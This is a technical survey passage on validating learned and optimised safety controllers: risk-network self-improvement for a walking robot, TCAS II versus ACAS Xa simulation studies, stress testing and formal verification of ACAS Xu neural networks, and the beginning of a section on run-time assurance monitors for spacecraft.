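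The most recent evidence on walking robots comes from *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which used a simulated four-legged Go2. The team started with a policy trained by RL to cross ground with bumps and dips. They trained a second network to score how risky each of 10,000 possible terrain shapes was for the robot in its current state. They used the scores to train a specialist policy on dangerous ground and to decide when the specialist should take over from the original policy. The failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000, as estimated from about 120,000 importance-sampled episodes for each system. Nearly half of the improvement came from letting the specialist take over at a lower risk score, without further training.

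The same risk network chose the training terrain, controlled the switch between policies and guided the final tests. If it underestimates the risk of some type of terrain, the specialist trains little on it, the system may keep using the original policy there, and the tests rarely include it. The improved system also failed 335 matched tests that the original policy had passed, while passing 681 that the original had failed. Chance may explain some of the new failures, but they are a reason to doubt that an improved policy fails only where its predecessor did.

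Random episodes would have been a practical way to check the result independently of the risk network. At the reported rates, 120,000 episodes would contain about 43 failures of the original policy and 18 of the improved system, enough to confirm the improvement.

The team also tested a real robot arm that put a banana on a plate, using a policy trained by imitation rather than RL. In 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2 to 3.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 6.6 percent for the improved system. The weights were so uneven that the 50 trials were only about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones for estimating an ordinary average. The team calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling those trials, so it cannot account for a type of failure that did not occur in them.

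## Airliner collision avoidance: measuring risk by simulated encounters

Airliners now carry TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tells pilots how to avoid a collision in the last minute before it would happen. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, estimates the time until the closest approach and applies fixed rules. It first gives a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory such as "climb" or "descend", which the crew must follow unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

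The intended successor, ACAS Xa, gives pilots largely the same advisories but takes them from a table computed in advance by maximising a reward. Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, compared the two systems in millions of simulated runs and found that the usual way of assessing them can understate the risk.

### How the table is made

*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers make such tables. They model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. For ACAS Xa, the state includes the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time until their closest approach. Each action is to issue a particular advisory or none. The reward function contains a large penalty for a near collision and smaller ones for disturbing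 the crew, for example by issuing an advisory or reversing one.

The program allows each quantity only a limited number of values, so that every combination becomes one cell of the table. For each cell s and advisory a, it calculates Q(s, a), the expected total reward from giving that advisory now and the best ones afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′).

The sum is over the possible states one step later, the maximum is over the advisories available in each state, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The program can use dynamic programming, starting at the closest approach, where it is clear which states are near collisions, and working backwards one step at a time.

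Suppose, with invented numbers and γ = 1, that the program has finished the cells for 9 seconds before the closest approach. The best value is −40 for a cell where the aircraft are converging and −1 for a cell where they are moving apart. From some cell at 10 seconds, issuing no advisory leads to the converging cell with probability 0.3 and to the other with probability 0.7, for an expected value of −12.7. A climb advisory carries a penalty of 5 but lowers the probability of converging to 0.05, for an expected value of −7.95. The climb is better, so the program uses −7.95 as this cell's value when it moves on to 11 seconds.

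Sensor errors leave the exact state uncertain in flight, so the software gives each possible state a probability. It averages each advisory's stored values, weighted by those probabilities, and picks the advisory with the highest average. It also adds some penalties during flight, for instance to prevent a descend advisory close to the ground. The tables take up 80 megabytes for ACAS Xa and 5 gigabytes for ACAS Xu, a version for drones. Researchers have compressed the ACAS Xu tables into neural networks.

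Stroeve classes dynamic programming as offline RL for a completely known system. The developers supply the transition probabilities T, and the calculation is finished before any flight. In trial-and-error learning, as with the simulated humanoid, the program has no T and estimates the value of actions from the episodes it runs, so it can easily miss an outcome that occurs once in 100,000 episodes. Dynamic programming weights that outcome by its exact probability in T, as long as the model includes it. The resulting policy is optimal for the model, but real aircraft move continuously rather than jumping between the model's cells, and pilots may not behave as T assumes.

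The developers still set the penalties partly by trial and error. At first they penalised only near collisions and a few types of advisory. They simulated the resulting table, judged its behaviour, changed the penalties and recalculated it, and ended up with a much longer list.

### A standard without a service record

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had a technical standard for ACAS Xa since February 2020, and it stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II equipment in March 2022. By September 2023, nobody had applied for approval under the new standard, according to Maggard's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023). Larger airliners in the European Union have been allowed to carry either system since 10 March 2025, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision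 Avoidance* reported in June 2026 that ACAS Xa was still not deployed. A product manager at the manufacturer ACSS expected deployment between 2035 and 2040, because US rules require ACAS Xa only on entirely new aircraft types.

A collision near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people, has put pressure on that timetable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended requiring ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. In November 2026, US lawmakers agreed in principle to a different requirement, for receivers that show crews nearby traffic, but UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) notes that Congress had yet to approve the agreement.

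ACAS Xa would probably not have prevented that collision. Both systems suppress resolution advisories at low altitude, and an FAA manager told the NTSB that either would have given only a traffic advisory, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

ACAS Xa has no record of airline service, so the evidence for it comes from simulation. Aircraft rarely come close to one another, so simulating whole flights would waste nearly all the computing time. Analysts instead simulate encounters, each covering about a minute around the closest approach.

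MIT Lincoln Laboratory built its US encounter model from nine months of radar data, which covered 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. The model is a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables in which, for example, the likely rates of climb depend on altitude. The model is in effect the operational profile, because analysts can draw as many new encounters from it as they need, in roughly the proportions the radar recorded.

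The unsafe event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) tested the now-standard version of TCAS II on 500,000 encounters drawn from the US model by importance sampling. Without any system, 3,100 in every million encounters ended in a near mid-air collision. When both aircraft had TCAS II and both crews responded, about 49 did. The risk ratio is therefore 49/3,100, or 1.6 percent. The radar data contained 0.0163 encounters per flight hour, so the rate with TCAS II is about one near mid-air collision per 1.2 million flight hours. Roughly a fifth of these remaining near mid-air collisions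 were induced, meaning the aircraft would have stayed farther apart without TCAS.

The risk ratio depends on the mix of encounters in the model, so an error in that mix changes the result, although an error in the overall encounter rate cancels out. In an older European model, more aircraft are climbing or descending than in the US model, which makes their paths harder to predict. The same version of TCAS II has a risk ratio of 2.0 percent with the European model. If one crew ignores its advisories, the ratio is 20.2 percent, compared with 9.6 percent with the US model.

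According to Katz and colleagues, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets target ratios of 4 percent when both aircraft have a system and 18 percent when only one does. These ratios apply to working equipment. The FAA deals with faults separately, and Maggard explains that it classifies a missing or incorrect advisory as hazardous. It tolerates a higher failure probability than usual for that category because air traffic controllers and pilots watching for other aircraft provide some protection.

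### Pilots who do not respond

The 1.6 percent figure is based on the standard pilot model, in which every crew waits 5 seconds after the first advisory and then accelerates up or down at 0.25 g. In ICAO's version of the model, crews respond to later advisories after 2.5 seconds, and they accelerate at 0.35 g if an advisory reverses or strengthens an earlier one.

Real crews are less reliable. Stroeve cites radar data on 80,955 US encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Crews responded in 62 percent of the encounters that did not involve parallel approaches. A European study of 1,176 advisories found that 8 seconds after a first advisory, crews had done nothing or the opposite of what it instructed in 10 percent of cases overall, and in 27 percent of cases where the advisory was to climb or descend.

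Validation studies usually simulate each encounter once with both crews responding and once with only one. If R is the probability that a pilot responds, they calculate

P = R · P(both respond) + (1 − R) · P(only one responds).

Risk ratios can replace the probabilities because they all have the same denominator. With the US figures for TCAS II and R = 0.9, the overall risk ratio is 0.9 × 1.59% + 0.1 × 9.61% = 2.4%.

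As Stroeve points out, the formula leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds. If each crew responds with probability 0.9, independently of the other, both respond in 81 percent of encounters, one does in 18 percent, and neither does in 1 percent. TCAS II has no effect when neither crew responds, so the risk ratio for those encounters is 100 percent. The overall risk ratio is 0.81 × 1.59 + 0.18 × 9.61 + 0.01 × 100 = 4.0 percent. The table repeats both calculations for the 62 percent in the US radar data.

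| Probability that a crew responds | Risk ratio, usual formula | Risk ratio, independent crews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 62% | 4.6% | 19.6% |

The 19.6 percent figure is probably too pessimistic. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, the most common reason for not following an advisory was that the crew could see the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. Crews may therefore ignore advisories mostly when the danger is lower. But the usual formula is clearly too optimistic whenever an appreciable share of crews do not respond, and the term it omits soon becomes the largest one.

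### The official comparison

The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, which EUROCONTROL published in 2022, compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II in encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. According to Stroeve's summary, ACAS Xa had a safety benefit of 16 to 24 percent when pilots followed the advisories, and 47 percent when one of the two crews did not. It also gave about 60 percent fewer resolution advisories. In some situations it did worse than TCAS II.

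A 20 percent benefit would lower a risk ratio from 2.0 to 1.6 percent. The ratio changes more when crews respond 90 percent of the time instead of perfectly.

Thirty billion hours is ten times the failure-free period needed to demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours, so more simulation would add little to the precision of these results. Their accuracy depends on how well the simulation represents the encounters, the sensors and the pilots.

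### Stroeve's simulations

Stroeve tested the sensor and pilot assumptions with CAVEAT, a simulator developed for EUROCONTROL. In each set of 50,000 encounters, both aircraft carried the same system and came closest to each other at an altitude of 12,000 feet. Some sets had only straight flight paths, while others included horizontal turns, changes in vertical speed, or both. In half of the sets, every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision if nobody had reacted. Stroeve ran each encounter 20 times with different random sensor errors, for a total of a million runs per set.

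The table gives the number of near mid-air collisions that remained per 10,000 such encounters, with TCAS II first and ACAS Xa second. In the last two columns, each crew ignores its first advisory 10 percent of the time and reacts with varying speed and strength. "Flexible" crews may still follow a later advisory, while "stubborn" crews stick to their first decision.

| Flight paths | Standard crews | Flexible crews | Stubborn crews |
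|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 / 0 | 12 / 14 | 111 / 103 |
| Turns | 21 / 0.5 | 39 / 31 | 134 / 119 |
| Vertical changes | 18 / 16 | 47 / 43 | 163 / 154 |
| Turns and vertical changes | 39 / 34 | 76 / 95 | 195 / 211 |

With standard crews, ACAS Xa does at least as well as TCAS II in every row. Its greatest advantage is in turns, where TCAS II occasionally gives its first resolution advisory too late to prevent a near mid-air collision. But how the crews respond affects the number of collisions far more than the choice of system. In the bottom row, replacing TCAS II with ACAS Xa prevents 5 near mid-air collisions if the crews are standard, whereas replacing standard crews with stubborn ones adds more than 150. In 1 percent of encounters, neither stubborn crew responds, so every row includes 100 near mid-air collisions that no advisory could prevent.

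The ranking in the bottom row reverses when crews behave less predictably, even if every crew responds and only the speed and strength of the response vary. ACAS Xa then has 49 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 46 for TCAS II. For turns alone, the same variation makes near mid-air collisions six times as frequent with ACAS Xa, although they remain much rarer than with TCAS II.

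Responding late to a collision avoidance advisory can be more dangerous than not responding. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* describes two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa that pass 659 feet apart vertically if both crews respond normally. If the second crew does nothing, the first receives a new advisory to climb, and the aircraft pass 450 feet apart. But if the second crew responds late, its aircraft levels off just as the first begins to climb. The second crew then receives an advisory to descend, which leads to a near mid-air collision.

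The other half of the sets contained near misses, in which the aircraft would have passed 110 to 500 feet apart vertically. Advisories sometimes turned these into near mid-air collisions. In encounters with both turns and vertical changes, this happened 485 times in a million with ACAS Xa and 338 times with TCAS II. However, ACAS Xa also resolved about 500 more of every million encounters heading for a near mid-air collision than TCAS II did. On these figures, ACAS Xa's overall advantage disappears if such near misses are more than about 3.4 times as common as encounters heading for a near mid-air collision. Stroeve's encounters cannot be used to tell whether they are, because their characteristics come from uniform distributions rather than from radar data.

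### Correcting for altimeter error

Altimeter errors can be large enough to hide a near mid-air collision. Stroeve gave each altimeter an error with a standard deviation of about 54 feet, or 76 feet for the difference between the two aircraft. The usual method simulates each encounter once with perfect altimeters and adds the error afterwards. If the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and d feet vertically in the simulation, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision is

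P = Φ((100 − d)/76) − Φ((−100 − d)/76),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A simulated separation of 200 feet gives 9.4 percent, and one of 1,376 feet gives practically zero.

In one of Stroeve's examples, two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending and only one crew responds to its advisories. With perfect sensors, that crew first receives an advisory to keep descending and, 5 seconds later, one to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart. With small sensor errors, the second advisory can instead be to descend faster, and the aircraft then nearly collide. The usual correction cannot reproduce this because it changes the separation only after the advisories have been given, whereas real sensor errors can change the advisories.

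The next table shows how much the estimated risk rose, in percent, when Stroeve simulated altimeter errors throughout the encounter instead of adding them at the end. It omits straight paths because they produced almost no near mid-air collisions.

| Flight paths | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Vertical changes | 8.0% | 20% |
| Turns and vertical changes | 5.8% | 10% |

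The 63 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 66 near mid-air collisions in a million runs. Each encounter was run 20 times, so as few as four encounters could have produced all 66. Stroeve's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the runs as independent. Still, the increase is larger for ACAS Xa in all three rows, and this remained true when Stroeve included the other sensor errors.

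The usual correction therefore makes ACAS Xa look better against TCAS II than the full simulation does. In encounters with vertical changes, the estimated risk with ACAS Xa is 19 percent lower than with TCAS II under the correction, but only 10 percent lower in the full simulation. In encounters that also include turns, the estimated risks are equal under the correction, but the risk with ACAS Xa is about 5 percent higher in the full simulation.

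The European validation also used this correction, so the 16 to 24 percent benefit it found may be too high. Stroeve's results do not show by how much. They cover one altitude and an artificial mix of encounters, and they come from a development version of ACAS Xa that ran without the satellite-based position data it can receive from other aircraft. Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is safer.

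Stroeve suggests that the correction favours ACAS Xa because the developers may have tuned the system to it. They repeatedly changed the penalties and kept the versions that scored well in simulation. If they calculated those scores with the usual correction, they could have selected tables whose failures the correction misses. The rules in TCAS II have had much less of this detailed optimisation.

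Stroeve did not test this hypothesis by tuning a new table with full simulations. The developers may also have left some sensor errors out of the optimisation, which could make ACAS Xa more sensitive to them regardless of how its scores were calculated. Outsiders would find it hard to tell, because the published standard for ACAS Xa includes neither the decision model nor the reward function. Either way, Stroeve's advice to validate the system with different models from those used to design it is sensible.

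### Adaptive stress testing

A risk ratio gives developers little idea of how the remaining near mid-air collisions happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) used RL to search for these collisions in simulations of an early prototype of ACAS X. The search needs only a simulator that it can run and control, whereas formal proofs generally require a simplified version of the system.

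The search program chooses the random numbers that determine what the pilots intend to do at each second, such as turning or climbing. Its reward for each step is the logarithm of that step's probability. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence of events has the highest total. A run that ends without a near mid-air collision receives a large penalty, which shrinks the closer the aircraft came to each other. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and spends more time on the promising ones.

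Adaptive stress testing found near mid-air collisions in 18 percent of the two-aircraft encounters and 25 percent of the three-aircraft encounters. These figures are the shares of starting situations from which the program found some path to a near mid-air collision, however unlikely, so they are not failure probabilities. Unlike importance sampling, adaptive stress testing does not estimate how often such paths occur. Given the same computing time, it found many more near mid-air collisions than random simulation did.

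Nearly all the failures had more than one cause. Several involved aircraft that crossed in altitude during the pilot's 5-second delay. An aircraft could then already be below the other one when its advisory to climb began, and a reversal came too late. Others involved fast turns, or a pilot who was already manoeuvring against the advisory when it arrived.

In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same advice and converged without gaining any vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and the messages within different pairs can conflict. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

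Some of the failures are less likely in reality than in the simulation. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories, but a real pilot who had received one would be less inclined to climb suddenly towards the other aircraft. The search also missed some kinds of failure, because it could vary only what the simulator randomized. The simulated sensors were perfect and every pilot responded after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found the altimeter errors and late reactions that caused near mid-air collisions in Stroeve's runs. Adding both to the simulator would allow the same program to search for them.

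## Collision avoidance by neural network: exhaustive checking against simulation

Adaptive stress testing can find ways for two aircraft to collide, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist. Several groups have tried to prove that there are none for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Its five advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

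In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues report that the original ACAS Xu table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned-out version takes up about 2 gigabytes, which may still be too much for certified drone hardware. The developers of an early prototype therefore trained 45 neural networks, which together take up about 5 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

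### Why one answer is not enough

The first proofs about these networks concerned their outputs for single inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) describes how a program called Reluplex tested early ACAS Xu networks against ten rules. One rule requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex checks every input that meets a rule's conditions, so a proof covers infinitely many positions.

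But the drone gets a new advisory every second. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right would obey the rule each time, while the drone flew almost straight at the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, found a similar problem in a simplified system that gives climb and descend advisories. If the pilot responded 3 seconds late, their analysis could not rule out that the network would keep reversing its advice until the aircraft collided. Breaking the rule doesn't prove that the system is unsafe either, because the next advisory may correct the mistake.

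Some researchers now calculate the probability that a network breaks a rule, which is different from the probability of a collision. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives guaranteed bounds on the share of inputs for which a network violates one of the ACAS Xu rules, assuming all inputs are equally likely. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) improves on most of an earlier tool's bounds for the same rule.

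### Tracing collisions backwards

Closed-loop verification also includes the movement of the aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run it on each one instead of analysing its layers.

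The program starts from the collisions, meaning all states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation left. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, these fall into 4 squares of position, 11 ranges of drone speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 last advisories and 2 cases for altitude (constant or changing). That makes 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program

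1. calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory,
2. runs the networks on every grid cell in that earlier region and keeps the cells where they would really have given that advisory,
3. repeats both steps from the cells that remain.

For example, if the last advisory was strong right, the drone was pointing 3 degrees further left a second earlier. If the network would have advised a weak right turn in that earlier state, the collision cannot have happened that way, so the program drops the cell.

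The group is safe if the program runs out of cells. If it instead gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. Rounding might have caused this collision, so the program replays the encounter without rounding. If the collision disappears, the program makes the grid finer and tries again.

Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight, both speeds are constant, the sensors are perfect, and the drone obeys every advisory immediately. Even under these ideal conditions, the program usually took less than a minute to find a collision when the networks were unrounded.

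In the most worrying case, the drone is flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. The drone has already cleared the intruder's path. The published starting positions imply that the two would pass about 4,300 feet apart if both kept flying straight. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the network advises a right turn and keeps the drone turning right for the remaining 54 seconds. This takes the drone back into the intruder's path and within 254 feet of the intruder.

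In another case, the network switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump causes the collision. If they are right, encoding the angle differently might fix the problem, and a developer could hardly have learned that from a failure rate.

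Most of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and a grid twice as fine for position and speed. The proof succeeded after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a computer with 128 virtual processors. But few drones fly that fast, and the program found another collision at 964 feet per second.

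The proof covers only networks with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the drone. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in half a second, so a collision could fall between two checks. The checks would probably catch most such collisions from a slightly different starting position, but the proof does not guarantee it. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) studies controllers that act continuously instead, using an aircraft taxiing system as its example.

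These results all concern networks trained on a table from an early prototype, not the system in the ACAS Xu standard of December 2020. Bak and Tran also do not report testing the same encounters with the original table, so it is unclear whether compressing the table caused the collisions.

### What random simulation found

Bak and Tran then tested the same networks with random simulations, under the same ideal assumptions. They drew starting directions and speeds uniformly from the whole operating range and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each altitude case. Batches averaged 17.07 collisions in level flight, or about 1 in 88,000 encounters, and 0.07 with changing altitude, or about 1 in 21 million.

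The table compares the most extreme speeds at which each method found a collision, in feet per second.

| | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Level flight, fastest drone | 452 | 882 |
| Level flight, slowest intruder | 928 | 390 |
| Changing altitude, fastest drone | 343 | 964 |

With changing altitude, a single batch would contain no collisions about 93 percent of the time. An assessor who saw such a batch could correctly conclude from the zero-failure bound that fewer than 2 in a million encounters end in a collision, but could not infer that the networks always keep the aircraft apart.

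A counterexample found by exhaustive checking proves that a dangerous scenario exists, but it does not establish how probable that scenario is. Any one exact starting state has practically no chance of occurring, so the risk depends on how large the dangerous region around it is and how often aircraft enter that region.

A different operational profile can therefore greatly change the failure rate without affecting the counterexamples. Every simulated collision in level flight involved an intruder flying at 928 feet per second or more, which is faster than airliners normally cruise. If the drone met such fast aircraft a thousand times less often than in the simulation, these collisions would occur in about 1 in 88 million encounters. About three-quarters of the 150 million level-flight simulations had an intruder slower than 900 feet per second, and none of those ended in a collision. The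 failure rate at these speeds is therefore probably below 1 in 37 million, although the backward search proves that it isn't zero.

Such a rare collision matters more if its starting state recurs, because under the ideal assumptions the same starting state always leads to the same result. A drone that patrols the same route beside a busy airway could meet one dangerous geometry far more often than random sampling suggests, and someone who wanted to cause a collision could choose that geometry deliberately.

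The prototype's developers had also simulated 1.5 million encounters, but with sensor noise and more realistic manoeuvres. They estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. That figure is closer to what an operator needs, but as Bak and Tran point out, it does not show whether the noise or the networks caused the near collisions.

Worst-case analysis needs assumptions about the environment too. No system can escape every intruder, because a faster one can chase the drone until they collide. The analyst therefore has to limit what the intruder may do, and a proof is only as relevant as those limits are realistic. Designers of such tables give unusual manoeuvres a low probability, but a proof has to hold for every permitted manoeuvre, however unlikely. To prove anything, Julian and Kochenderfer had to permit a narrower range of accelerations and turns than the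 table's designers had assumed.

### Proofs that run forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer worked forwards from the starting states, as Dong and colleagues did for the underwater vehicle, but divided the possible states into small cells. Their program kept computing which cells the aircraft could reach a second later until it found no new ones. If none of the reachable cells contained a collision, the system was safe indefinitely.

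They applied this to two simplified systems they had built and published, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. VerticalCAS remained safe even if the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared. With HorizontalCAS, the aircraft stayed at least 1,046 feet apart if they followed the expected turn rates exactly, but the proof failed when the rates varied slightly. Networks retrained to give advisories sooner tolerated variations of 0.2 degrees per second. The method could not prove HorizontalCAS safe with position errors of up to 5 percent, or when both aircraft flew at the same speed, but these failed proofs may be false alarms.

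Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, 2020) used forward reachability on the ACAS Xu networks themselves and checked every instant rather than once a second. They could not determine whether 9.7 percent of the starting states were safe. In most of these, the intruder approached from the left or right, and Clavière and colleagues suggest that a drone could switch to a more robust controller in such cases. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved ten level-flight scenarios safe with two different tools. On average, one tool took less than 3 minutes per scenario and the other took 39 hours.

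| Study | Drone and intruder speeds (ft/s) | Starting states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | 200 and 185 | All at the edge of sensor range | Proved safe |
| Clavière and colleagues | 700 and 600 | All at 8,000 feet | 90.3% proved safe |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Ten fixed pairs | Ten areas of 10,000 by 400 feet | All proved safe |
| Bak and Tran, rounded inputs | 1,000–1,200 and 0–1,200 | All beyond 60,760 feet | Proved safe |

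The last three rows concern the prototype networks in which Bak and Tran found collisions. The proofs are consistent with those collisions because they cover other speeds and starting positions. But someone who read only that all ten scenarios were safe could easily get too favourable an impression of the networks.

### Safe regions for the original table

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines a development version of the ACAS Xa table rather than a network. It models the aircraft as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden events such as a new advisory.

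For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, meaning the intruder positions from which following the advisory will prevent a near mid-air collision. Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft's altitude changes by at least

v₀t + ½at²

in the first t seconds, where v₀ is its initial vertical speed and a is a quarter of gravity, until it is climbing at the advised rate. After that, it gains at least 25 feet per second. The pilot may climb faster, so an intruder is safe if it always stays more than 100 feet below this path whenever the aircraft are close horizontally. A theorem prover called KeYmaera checked the proof for all such positions and for unlimited time. The proof assumes perfect sensors, an intruder in straight flight at constant speed, and no turns by either aircraft.

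Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with the table at all 648.6 billion of its grid points. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the table's advisory was outside its safe region at 2.3 percent of the points, although a safe advisory was available. The other 97.7 percent cannot all be counted as safe, because they include points where no advisory could be proved safe.

The 2.3 percent figure is also not a collision rate. The grid points are closer together at small vertical separations, where danger is more likely, and the comparison does not weight them by how often they occur in flight. The proof assumes that the pilot follows the same advisory forever, whereas ACAS X might correct it a few seconds later. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out positions between grid points, where the system interpolates and can choose an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring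 point.

Some of the counterexamples were useful regardless of their frequency. In one, an aircraft is climbing towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet above it and descending. Without an advisory, they would swap altitudes and pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table advises the pilot not to climb, so the aircraft levels off and the intruder descends onto it about 20 seconds later. The cause was largely a poor estimate of when the two aircraft would meet, which the developers then set out to improve.

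### From safe regions to neural networks

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, applied these safe regions to neural networks for the simplified vertical system. They turned the hybrid-system proof into a rule for single inputs, which requires the network to choose an advisory that is safe according to the proof whenever one exists. Under the proof's assumptions, a network that always follows this rule keeps the aircraft apart indefinitely. Checking the network's output for each input separately is therefore enough if the rule comes from a closed-loop proof.

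The exhaustive check used intruders in level flight and covered eight networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict". Two were safe, and the other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of unsafe inputs. In one example, the network first advises a climb and then a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows 6 seconds later. The method does not check whether earlier advisories could have brought the aircraft into these regions, so some of them may never occur in flight. The two networks that were safe against level intruders failed a partial check against climbing and descending ones.

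In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues ran their networks on every grid point of the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS tables and, wherever a network's advisory differed from the table's, stored the table's advisory in a list of corrections. In use, the program checks this list first and runs the network only if the list has no entry. It rounds any state between grid points to the nearest grid point. The combined system is guaranteed to match the original table at every grid point, so it also reproduces any dangerous advice in that table.

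The networks were right at 99.65 percent of the points for HorizontalCAS and 97.77 percent for VerticalCAS. With the corrections, the systems take up 4.8 and 223 mebibytes, which Christensen and colleagues compare with 4 gibibytes for a full ACAS X table. But the simplified tables for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS have only about 2.2 million and 36.5 million grid points, so storing the best advisory for each point in one byte would take about 2 and 35 mebibytes, with no neural network to verify.

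A network could still save space in the full ACAS Xu, where Christensen and colleagues estimate that each network would have to learn about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. They have not built a system of that size, and they expect both the networks and the lists of corrections to be much larger.

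## Spacecraft and fighter aircraft: learned control under a safety monitor

Developers could store corrections for the collision-avoidance networks because they had a table of correct answers. Most control tasks have no such table, but run-time assurance can override a policy without one. A monitor predicts where the policy's next command would take the vehicle, and if a trusted backup controller could not recover from there, the backup takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the name Simplex for designs that switch between two complete controllers in this way.

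In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe how the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the idea to simulated spacecraft that learn to dock with or inspect other spacecraft. Such manoeuvres are risky even without machine learning. In 2005, after a series of faults, the pre-programmed DART spacecraft ran into the satellite it was meant to approach.

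### When to hand over control

Suppose a spacecraft is a distance d from its target and approaching at speed v. Its thrusters can brake at a rate of at most a, and it can safely touch the target at any speed up to s. Ignoring orbital motion, braking from v to s takes a distance of (v² − s²)/2a, so the backup can prevent a crash as long as

d ≥ (v² − s²)/2a.

The monitor has to check this for the state after the policy's next command, because by then it may be too late to intervene. If the policy proposes an acceleration u for T seconds, the new speed and distance are

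v′ = v + uT and d′ = d − vT − ½uT².

The monitor accepts the command if d′ ≥ (v′² − s²)/2a; otherwise, the backup brakes at full power. The table shows the result for a spacecraft approaching at 1 m/s, with a = 0.05 m/s², s = 0.2 m/s and one decision per second. All of these numbers are invented.

| Proposed command | Speed after one second | Smallest distance at which the monitor accepts it |
|---|---|---|
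| Full thrust forwards | 1.05 m/s | 11.65 m |
| Coast | 1.00 m/s | 10.6 m |
| Full braking | 0.95 m/s | 9.6 m |

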